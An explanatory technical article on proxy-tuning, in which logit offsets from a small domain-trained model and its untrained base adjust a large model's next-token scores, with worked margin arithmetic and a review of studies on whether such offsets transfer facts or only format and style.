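# Adding domain knowledge to a large language model with logit offsets from a small one

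## Logit offsets and what it means for a model to hold knowledge

A logit offset is a correction that two small language models supply to a large one as it generates text. One small model has had extra training on a domain such as medicine or contract law, and the other has not. The method adds the difference between their next-word scores to the large model's scores, without changing the large model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

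Logit offsets are meant for a common situation in which an organisation can train a small language model but not a large one. A hospital group, for example, may have millions of words of clinical notes and enough hardware to train a model with a few billion weights, while a model ten times larger is beyond its budget or belongs to a company that keeps the weights private. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes the private case, in which the organisation can only send text to the model and receive text back through an API, so it can't inspect the weights or run the calculations that training requires. A small model trained on clinical notes learns abbreviations, the layout of a discharge summary and perhaps which drug treats which condition. Researchers disagree about whether the drug facts transfer to the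 large model along with the layout, and the question is difficult partly because they must determine what the large model already knew.

### Tokens, logits and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token in that vocabulary, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a token $y$ with logit $v_y$,

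$$\text{softmax}(v)_y = \frac{e^{v_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{v_{y'}}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because it cancels. Adding a number $d$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by $e^d$. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Under greedy decoding it always picks the likeliest token; under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous.

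In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Continued pretraining extends this training on raw text from one domain. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers, to shape how the model responds. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning differ partly in the amount of data. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, place the common uses of fine-tuning at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect different behaviour at the scale where it amounts to continued pretraining. Direct tuning means training the large model's own weights on the same kind of data that the small model received. The hospital group cannot do this, but researchers often can, and they use the result as the standard of comparison.

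### The offset formula

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, gave the method its usual name, proxy-tuning. It involves three models. The large model is the one whose output the user wants to adjust. The small base model is a small pretrained model before any domain training, and the expert is that same small model afterwards. Papers often call the small base model the "anti-expert", because its scores enter with a minus sign. Writing $s$ for each model's logits, the next-token probabilities are

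$$p = \text{softmax}\big[\, s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{small base}})\,\big]$$

The part in brackets after $\alpha$ is the logit offset, and $\alpha$ is the offset strength, which standard proxy-tuning fixes at 1. At each step, all three models receive the prompt and the text so far, and each returns its logits. The program computes the sum, picks a token and adds it to the text for all three models. The offset is therefore recomputed at every position.

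Suppose that after "the patient received 5" the large model gives "mg" and "tablets" a probability of 50% each, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The small base model also scores them equally, but clinical training has raised the expert's logit for "mg" by 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the large model's probability for "mg" rises to 88%. It would be 73% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 98% with $\alpha = 2$.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same formula at $\alpha = 1$ in a different way. They multiply the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the small base model's, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. This is equivalent to adding logit offsets because logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant for each model at each step, and softmax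 cancels constants. They treat fine-tuning as maximizing a reward with a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. Any fine-tuned model is the best solution for some reward, and the log of the ratio of its probabilities to the pretrained model's recovers that reward. The formula then applies a reward learned at small scale to a large pretrained model. Doing so token by token is an approximation, since the exact version would rescale over every possible complete response.

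Liu and colleagues point out that at $\alpha = 1$ the sum also equals the expert's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large model and the small base model. On this reading, the method starts with a small specialist and adds whatever larger-scale pretraining provides. Both readings describe the same arithmetic, so we cannot tell from the formula alone which model a correct answer came from.

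Proxy-tuning requires the three models to share a vocabulary, since the sum makes sense only if each position in the list of logits stands for the same token. The models need not belong to the same family, and Liu and colleagues suggest that existing techniques for combining models with different vocabularies could help when the vocabularies don't match. Proxy-tuning also requires access to the large model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step.

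Commercial services seldom return the full scores required. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns log-probabilities for at most five top tokens per position. Liu and colleagues worked within that limit on GPT-3.5, whose interface also would not continue a partly written response, so they had to limit themselves to multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Access has since narrowed in places. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although another user's post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes obtaining them with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's forum reports that those two models return no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Anthropic's *OpenAI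 SDK compatibility* page states that the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities.

Proxy-tuning therefore suits organisations that can download and run a large model but cannot afford to train it. If a closed service accepts logit corrections, its customers can use a weaker method from Cohen and colleagues, which adds the same list of corrections at every step. Because the list is fixed, it can make a word more likely everywhere but cannot favour different drug names after different diagnoses.

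### When a model holds a fact

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as the USA, capital, Washington D.C. The same fact can appear as a sentence in an encyclopaedia or as a question with its answer. A model may complete the sentence correctly but answer the question incorrectly, so researchers who want to know what knowledge a model holds ask many times and in more than one way.

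*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful scheme for grading how well a model knows a fact. The scheme uses ten prompts per question, each opening with a different set of four worked examples of similar questions. The model answers each prompt once with greedy decoding and 16 times with sampling, giving 170 answers in all, and the pattern of correct answers determines which of four grades the fact receives.

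| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed for the grade | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Correct for some prompts | Not needed for the grade | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
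| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a simpler version with three grades, based on whether the model answers correctly under all, some or none of the prompts. In either version, the large model holds a fact if it can produce that fact under some suitable prompt or sampling, even if it usually does not. The knowledge is missing if no prompt or sampling produces the fact.

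A single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), a model asked for the capital of Washington state answers "Seattle" while giving "Olympia" a high probability. Greedy decoding discards "Olympia" because "Seattle" scores higher. Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but cannot say which band played its first gig there.

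To address this, they use a very favourable prompt. They either cut off the Wikipedia passage containing the fact just before the answer and let the model continue, or follow the passage with a direct question. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct, they count the fact as encoded. To count as known, the fact must pass the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage, two in each direction. They switch off step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. A fact graded Unknown on ordinary questions could still count as encoded under this test.

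Even many sampled answers can fail to show what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs, each made of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, in which the correct answer scores higher. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier that reads its internal states. For some questions, the classifier ranks the right answer first even though it never appears in 1,000 sampled answers. The output probabilities matter more directly for logit offsets, because the offset changes the large model's output scores but not its internal states.

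"Missing" knowledge therefore always means knowledge that the tests could not detect in the model. The safest examples are events after the large model's training data ended and the contents of private documents. Even on these, the model may answer correctly by guessing, especially when the question offers four options.

### What the expert may have learned

Domain training can teach an expert a format, such as ending every solution with four hash signs and a number, or a style, such as a formal or sarcastic tone. It can also teach a skill, such as breaking a word problem into steps or writing a function that runs, and facts, such as names, dates and dosages, which good form alone can't supply. An offset may transfer any of these to the large model, and a benchmark score usually combines their effects.

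Zhao and colleagues call the contrast between customising a model for a task and injecting knowledge "a distinction without a difference". Their examples move gradually from one to the other: writing British English, writing as a British person, writing as an England footballer, and writing as though England had won the World Cup. Their objection is fair as far as training goes, since the same procedure teaches all of these. Writing code with an unfamiliar library also combines the two, because it requires both programming skill and the exact names of the library's functions. The distinction still matters for the hospital group, which can easily correct a badly laid-out summary but may not notice a wrong dose.

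### How researchers score the results

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer or a listed alternative. A model that holds a fact but states it in a conversational sentence scores zero on that question, so a gain in exact match may come entirely from a change in answer format.

For code the usual measure is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs passes the problem's automatic tests. If a model writes $n$ programs of which $c$ pass, the estimate is

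$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{10} \Big/ \binom{n}{10}$$

The measure gives generous credit for occasional success, so it can hide whether a model finds a solution occasionally or every time.

Researchers can measure perplexity without test questions. They take text from the domain that the model has not trained on, average the negative log-probability the model gives each actual token, and take the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but most tokens in a clinical note are ordinary words and set phrases, so perplexity can fall a good deal without the model giving the correct drug names any higher probability.

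Gap closed compares the offset with direct tuning:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with offset} - \text{score of large model alone}}{\text{score after direct tuning} - \text{score of large model alone}}$$

If the large model scores 40 alone, 55 with the offset and 60 after direct tuning, the offset has closed 75% of the gap. This percentage is unstable when direct tuning helps little. It also leaves out the expert's own score. If the expert scored 58 alone in this example, the large model would be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, on which the small fine-tuned model counts as zero and the large fine-tuned model as one, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

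### Three views of what passes across

The main disagreement is over facts that the expert has learned and the large model lacks. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the large model's knowledge to its pretraining and call the offset a "behavior delta", meaning the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's behavior. If that is right, an offset from clinical training helps a large model express medical knowledge it already has but does little for a drug approved last month. A more hopeful view is that the offset can supply the missing fact itself, because training on the new drug raises the expert's logit for its name and the formula adds that increase to the large model's logit. Liu and colleagues used an offset this way, training a small model on news articles and applying the resulting offset to GPT-3.5, whose reported training data stopped in September 2021. A third approach is to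 drop the subtraction and treat the small model as a separate source, taking a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, which is called interpolation.

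## What the arithmetic does with facts the large model knows and facts it lacks

We can use the offset formula to settle part of this disagreement without an experiment. If we know the three models' logits for a right and a wrong answer, we can calculate how likely each answer becomes. We can't use the formula to predict which logits training produces in practice.

### The margin identity

Compare a right token $a$ with a wrong token $b$ at one position in the text. A model's margin $m$ is the log-probability it gives $a$ minus the log-probability it gives $b$. This equals the difference between the two logits. A margin of 0 is a tie, a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the right token, and a negative margin favours the wrong one. Subtracting the formula's score for $b$ from its score for $a$ gives

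$$m_{\text{combined}} = m_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(m_{\text{expert}} - m_{\text{small base}})$$

The combined model keeps the large model's full margin and adds only the change that training made to the small model's margin. An expert that strongly favors the correct answer therefore adds nothing if the small base model already favored it by the same margin.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, wanted a 27-billion-parameter model to forget company mergers so that investors could test its forecasts on past data. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the mergers to forget and another on mergers to keep. They then subtracted the first copy's logits from the second's and added the difference to the large model's logits. From 294 large American deals, they kept only those that the large model usually named and the small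 one rarely did, because they expected fine-tuning to change the small model's logits less on deals it already knew.

On the 41 deals that remained, the offset significantly reduced how often the large model named the real target when asked, as if it were a year earlier, what a company might buy. So an offset can change which names the model gives, as well as its tone. Removing a name is easier than supplying one, though, because any other company can take its place.

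At $\alpha = 1$ the identity can also be written as

$$m_{\text{combined}} = m_{\text{expert}} + (m_{\text{large}} - m_{\text{small base}})$$

If the large model and the small base model have equal margins, the bracket is zero and the combined model's margin equals the expert's. This seems to happen at most positions in ordinary text. Mitchell and colleagues compared the combined model's probabilities with the expert's and found them close for most tokens and far apart for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the tokens with a large difference was part of the calorie figure.

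### A fact the large model holds

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small base model spreads its probability over a year of birth and two cities. Fine-tuning has trained the expert to answer with a place, but not to pick the right city. The large model gives more probability to the right city than to the wrong one, but does not reliably answer the question asked. The logits below are invented to follow that pattern.

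| Next token | Large model | Small base model | Expert | Offset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 4 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 6 |
| Wrong city | 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 3 |
| Year | 5 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The large model alone gives the year a probability of 72% and the right city 27%. The expert cannot tell the two cities apart and gives each 49%. The combination gives the right city about 94%. The right city's logit is 3 higher than the wrong city's in both the large model and the sum, so that lead comes entirely from the large model. The offset makes the year less likely relative to both cities.

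Now suppose the large model has no information about which city is right, so both of its city logits are 1. The sums become 3, 3 and 2, and the cities tie at 42% each. The answer will usually be a city, as the question requires, but it is as likely to be the wrong city as the right one. Mitchell and colleagues' view predicts both results.

The cities tie here because the expert hasn't learned which one is right. If training had also taught it the right city, so that its city logits were 5 and 3, the small model's margin would have risen from 0 to 2, and the same large model with the new offset would give the right city a probability of 84%. The arithmetic therefore allows an offset to supply a fact the large model lacks. But if the small base model had already favoured the right city by 2, with logits of 3 and 1, the offset would again be +2 for both cities and they would tie, even though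 both small models had learned the answer. Offsets are better suited to new events and private documents, because the small base model can't have learned them beforehand.

### An outdated fact

A large model that lacks a fact may assign a higher logit to an outdated answer, such as the drug that a treatment guideline recommended before its last revision, rather than have a margin near zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small base model's logits for the old and new drug are 3 and 0, and that training on the new guideline changes them to 1 and 3. The small model's margin for the new drug rises by 5, from −3 to 2. The effect of this change on the large model's answer depends on the large model's original margin.

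| Large model's logits (old, new) | Its margin for the new drug | Offset strength | Combined margin | Probability of the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 5, 1 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 7, 1 | −6 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 7, 1 | −6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

The whole change of 5 goes towards the new answer when the large model lacks the fact. If the large model strongly favours the old answer, most of the change is used to cancel that preference, and in the third row it is too small to do so. This happens because training changed the small model only enough to correct its own mistake. By the regrouped identity, the new answer wins at $\alpha = 1$ only if the expert's margin for it exceeds the amount by which the large model favours the old answer more than the small base model does. In the third row that amount is 3 and the expert's margin is 2. This may be common. Mitchell and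 colleagues found that larger-scale pretraining mainly improves factual accuracy, and a model that learned more facts from its training data may well favour the outdated ones more strongly too.

Raising the offset strength to 1.5 makes the new drug in the last row the preferred answer, but it also enlarges every other change that training made to the small model. Suppose the large model favours the right answer to an unrelated question by 2.5 logits, and training has accidentally shifted the small model by 2 logits towards a wrong one. The right answer's probability is then 62% at a strength of 1 but only 38% at 1.5.

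The formula also treats corrections and errors the same way. If the old drug in the example were still the right one, and the new one came from a mistake copied through a hospital's notes, the logits would be unchanged and the mistake would get 73%. The large model's confidence is the only protection against false facts, but it also makes outdated facts hard to replace. Any fixed strength that overturns an outdated fact will also overturn a correct one if the margins are the same.

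### Names that take several tokens

Drug names, surnames and company names often take several tokens, and the margin identity applies separately to each token. Under sampling, the probability of the whole name is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a name takes three tokens and the offset brings the first token's probability to 73%. If the large model has learned the name, it will probably complete it after the first token. With 99% for each of the other two tokens, the whole name comes out 72% of the time. If the large model hasn't learned the name, the offset has to raise the probability of all three tokens, and at 73% each, the whole name comes out 39% of the time.

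Greedy decoding produces a name if and only if each of its tokens has the highest score at its position. After the first syllable of a new drug's name, for instance, the large model may strongly favour the ending of an older drug's name that begins the same way, in which case the outdated-fact problem recurs in the middle of a word.

The small models must also predict the fact at the position where the large model is about to write it. Merchant and Levy describe a failure of this kind in numbered lists of stock recommendations. If the large model writes a company's name after "1." but the small models predict a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models' logits there may be mostly noise. If only one of the small models predicts the large model's layout, the differences in format do not cancel and the output can become unstable.

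An offset's effect can similarly depend on wording. Merchant and Levy also built offsets from trigram models, which predict each token from counts of three-token sequences. On a benchmark of news articles, these models were better than small neural ones at suppressing verbatim passages and slightly worse at suppressing knowledge tested by questions. The questions on which the trigram models worked tended to resemble the training text. Likewise, an expert that has learned a fact only in one article's wording may show no change in margin when a user asks about it in other words.

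### The offset as a reward

A short derivation shows where the reward in Mitchell and colleagues' account of the formula comes from. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response and $r(x,y)$ a reward. Fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the pretrained one. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, go through the algebra. Define

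$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

The same equation works in reverse. Taking logs and rearranging gives

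$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it does not affect which responses the reward favours. Put the expert in place of $\pi^*$ and the small base model in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the log of their ratio is the reward for which the expert is the ideal model. Using that reward with the large model as the reference gives

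$$\pi_{\text{combined}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small base}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

which is the offset formula for complete responses, with $\alpha = 1$ as the case that Mitchell and colleagues derived.

The exponent, or strength, sets how tightly the output is tied to the pretrained model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that multiplying the log-ratio by a number is equivalent to dividing the penalty $\beta$ by it. A strength of 1.5 therefore keeps the same reward but loosens the tie. They worked with models of a single size. In their example, a 7-billion-weight chat model was asked how to make a fake credit card, and at a strength of 1 it refused fluently. At 10, where the tie is very loose, it still refused but ran its words together.

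This account suits preferences better than facts. A preference for naming a place when someone asks where a person was born can apply equally to a small model and a large one. For a fact, the reward measures how far the small model had to move, and a large model may need to move further. In the drug example, the implied reward for the new answer over the old was 5 because the small base model started at −3 and finished at 2. Had it started at −1 and finished at 2, the reward would have been 3, even though the guideline was equally true. The method therefore assumes, as Fan and colleagues state, that the shift in the small model approximates the shift that fine-tuning would cause in the large one. They choose the strength of the offset separately at each step because a fixed value does not suit every token.

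### Normalising at each step

Proxy-tuning rescales the probabilities at each token, not over complete responses as the last formula requires, and the two procedures can favour different answers.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities, so the best completions should be physicists who also wrote books. They scored 200 completions by both procedures. Normalising at each token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a word like "a" is a likely start after either prompt.

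To see which scores matched the intended meaning, they used GPT-2 to score the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". GPT-2's scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the scores based on whole completions and 0.090 with the scores normalised at each token.

Chan and colleagues multiplied models together without subtracting one, so these figures do not measure the error in proxy-tuning. But proxy-tuning shares the cause of the error. The program chooses each token before it can check whether a good answer follows, and a bland opening may score higher than the first token of the right name. Chan and colleagues reduce the error by developing several partial texts at once, ten in their main experiments, and repeatedly dropping the weaker ones. For products of models, closer approximations to the exact ranking were mostly associated with higher accuracy.

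The token scores partly account for what comes later. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model's logits are always the ideal "soft Q-function" for some reward, so each token's score includes the reward still to come. But the expert's scores reflect the continuations that the expert would write. If it has learned a new drug's name, it may favour the first token of that name, which the large model then completes as a different name.

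### Very unlikely tokens

The formula doesn't limit how far an offset can raise a token's logit. Liu and colleagues showed this with GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems whose reference solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight expert on about 7,500 of these solutions and used it to steer pretrained models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Over 99.7% of the steered models' outputs put the answer after four hashes, a convention that only the expert had learned from the task's training data.

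If a large model gave the marker a millionth of the probability of its most likely next token, its margin would be about −14, and by the margin identity the offset would have to add more than 14 to overcome it. A large enough offset can therefore, in principle, bring out a drug name to which the large model gives almost no probability.

The marker was easy to learn, though, because it appeared in the same role in every solution, which gave the small model thousands of examples. A new drug may appear in only a handful of notes, in a different sentence each time, so the change in its margin may be much smaller.

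### Re-scoring only the top candidates

An offset can raise an unlikely token only if that token is still a candidate. Many programs first discard the large model's least likely tokens, which helps keep sampled text fluent. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the formula, did this before adding the offset, keeping the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the large model's probability. The paper notes that the offset then cannot bring back a discarded token.

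Restricting the candidates can help with facts the large model has learned, but it can also make missing facts impossible to supply. In the birthplace example, the large model gives 72% to the year, 27% to the right city and about 1% to the wrong one. A 90% cut removes only the wrong city, and the offset then raises the right city to 98%, compared with 94% without the cut. In the first outdated-drug example, with logits of 5 and 1, the large model gives the old drug 98%, so the same cut leaves it as the only candidate, and the new drug's probability is zero at any offset strength.

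How much this matters depends on the task. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that returned log-probabilities for only 100 tokens at each step. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts still fell from 52% to 11%. A sentence can continue harmlessly in many ways, and the top 100 tokens nearly always include some of them. A new name has no substitute, and it is even less likely to be among the candidates in a clinical method that re-scores only 20.

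Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler restriction based on the expert's candidates. They worried that dividing by the small base model's tiny probabilities could inflate nonsense tokens, so they applied the correction from the two pretrained models only to the expert's most likely tokens and kept the expert's own probability for the rest. Factual errors fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, when the corrected set held 95% of the expert's probability, but rose to about 0.35 when it held 90% or 80%. This filter does not remove a new fact that the expert strongly favours, so it avoids the problem in the drug example.

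*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restricts the choice further. The large model writes several multi-token continuations, and the two small models rank them by the log-ratio used as the reward above. The program keeps the best one and repeats the process. This method needs neither a shared vocabulary nor access to the large model's logits. It raised a 70-billion-weight model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, using small models that won only about 10% of the time. But the small models can choose only among continuations the large model has written, so they can't introduce a name that it never writes.

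Multiple-choice questions ease the restriction, because an answer letter can be a likely token even when the model would never have written the name beside it unprompted. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on recent news, they had to exclude only 1.8% of questions because no answer letter was among the five tokens they could see. For the other questions, they could see at least one letter, though not necessarily the right one.

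## The view that the knowledge comes from the large model

Mitchell and colleagues base their view on the idea that fine-tuning for conversation mainly teaches a model how to respond. If so, it should change small and large models in much the same way. An offset from the small model can then transfer that change to the large one, whose pretraining supplies the facts.

This view requires large models to hold facts that they often fail to state, and there is good evidence that language models do. Gekhman and colleagues found that a classifier reading three models' internal states detected 40% more knowledge on average than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) covers a newer family, Qwen3, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. A classifier could read the right answer from the models'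 internal states for 25% to 28% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 11.5% to 13.5% for a control trained on shuffled labels. An offset can't draw on knowledge that never affects the output scores, but these results show that models often hold the right fact when they give a wrong answer.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested the view with a method they called emulated fine-tuning. They varied the size of the pretrained model separately from the size of the models that supplied the offset, which gave four combinations.

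| | Offset from small models | Offset from large models |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pretrained model** | Small fine-tuned model | Down-scaling |
| **Large pretrained model** | Up-scaling | Large fine-tuned model |

The table includes the two fine-tuned models because any fine-tuned model equals its own pretrained version plus its own offset. Up-scaling is the same calculation as proxy-tuning. Down-scaling adds a large model's fine-tuning offset to a small pretrained model. It has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large fine-tuned model, but it shows what a better offset achieves without better pretraining.

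They ran the comparison on three families of models from 2023:

- Llama-1, with pretrained models of 7 and 65 billion weights. The fine-tuned versions were Vicuna models of 7 and 33 billion weights, which their developers had trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly.
- Llama-2, with pretrained and chat models of 7 and 70 billion weights.
- Falcon, with pretrained and chat models of 7 and 180 billion weights.

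Each model answered 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset contains everyday requests, such as requests for film recommendations or help with home repairs. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, often of scientific or political topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response. To measure helpfulness, it also estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with the response.

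Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality between the small fine-tuned model and the large one, averaged over the model families and datasets. It improved helpfulness less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality.

This is strong evidence that the up-scaled model uses the large model's knowledge. The small fine-tuned model and the up-scaled model use exactly the same offset, so the larger pretrained model must be the reason the up-scaled model makes fewer errors. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, too, the offset favours a place and the large model determines which one.

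In a further experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their offsets. A user could adjust the proportions to move the responses smoothly between the two aims. Adding the same mixtures to a 70-billion-weight model gave more help for a given amount of harm.

However, the main experiment could not have detected new facts in an offset, because the fine-tuning taught the models to hold conversations and gave them few new facts. A clinical expert model trained on text about a new drug, by contrast, would be given new facts. The results show that the large model's facts survive the addition of an offset, but they leave open whether an offset can add facts.

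The 70% figure also has weaknesses. GPT-4 counted only errors, not correct statements, so a model could improve its score by making fewer claims. Helpfulness also rose, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In the Llama-1 family, the largest Vicuna model was only about half the size of the large pretrained model, which made the standard of comparison easier to approach.

Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of paid human annotators on 100 ELI5 responses, about half of which contained an error according to GPT-4. The two agreed on whether a response contained any error 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 was right on at most 91% of the responses and the annotators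 on at most 70%. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the case for trusting it depends on the researchers' own labels for 30 responses.

### Trivia questions

Liu and colleagues tested factual recall more directly with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 expert on about 88,000 questions and answers, then added its offset to the pretrained 13- and 70-billion-weight models. For comparison, they trained both large models on the same questions. They scored answers by exact match, and the expert alone got 55.8%.

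| Large model | Alone | With offset | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | 36.8% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 84% |
| 70 billion weights | 45.2% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 98% |

At 70 billion weights, the offset did almost as well as direct tuning. The expert had little chance to learn the answers it was tested on, because the 11,313 test questions were separate from the training questions. It could learn from the training set to reply with a short name or phrase and then stop, which matters a great deal under exact-match scoring.

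The large models already held most of the answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on these models, gives TriviaQA scores of 79.6% for the untuned 13-billion-weight model and 87.6% for the 70-billion-weight one when the prompt contained five worked examples. Meta and Liu and colleagues used different subsets of the questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 points for the same untuned model. Without worked examples, Meta's scores were still 73.1% and 82.4%, so the low starting scores in the table probably reflect the prompt and the strict matching more than any lack of knowledge.

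Trivia is therefore a case where the large model already holds the knowledge, and the result at 70 billion weights fits Mitchell and colleagues' view well. The result at 13 billion fits it less well. The combination scored 55.9% and the expert 55.8%, a tie given that each score has a sampling error of about half a point. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, where the expert's own score counts as zero, the offset achieved 95% of the possible gain at 70 billion weights but only 3% at 13 billion.

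The 13-billion-weight model had extra knowledge to contribute. In Meta's tests with five worked examples, it scored 7.5 points more than the 7-billion-weight model, and after direct tuning it scored 3.7 points more than the expert. Almost none of this advantage appeared when Liu and colleagues used the offset. An organisation that had trained the 7-billion-weight expert would have done just as well using it alone, at a fraction of the running cost. The view explains where the extra facts come from when a larger model helps, but those facts may not appear in the answer.

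### Misleading questions

Liu and colleagues also used an offset from Llama-2's 7-billion-weight chat model to turn the larger pretrained models into assistants. At 70 billion weights, behaviour transferred almost completely, with the offset closing 97% of the gap on a test of open-ended instructions and all of it on a test of toxic language. The offset closed only 53% of the gap on arithmetic word problems.

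Their most surprising result came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One classifier labeled each written answer as true or false, and another labeled it as informative or not. In a multiple-choice version, the models picked from up to four options.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, alone | 56.9% | 90.7% | 49.1% | 38.6% |
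| 13 billion, with offset | 90.5% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| 13 billion, directly tuned | 87.3% | 93.0% | 80.4% | 61.6% |
| 70 billion, alone | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% | 42.3% |
| 70 billion, with offset | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| 70 billion, directly tuned | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 68.3% |

The models with an offset gave true answers more often than the directly tuned models, by 3.2 points at 13 billion weights and 6.5 points at 70 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage knowledge that the large model gained in pretraining. An offset doesn't change the large model's weights, so it can't cause that damage. If they are right, an offset, which takes less compute to train, may also sometimes be better than direct tuning at bringing out facts the large model already holds.

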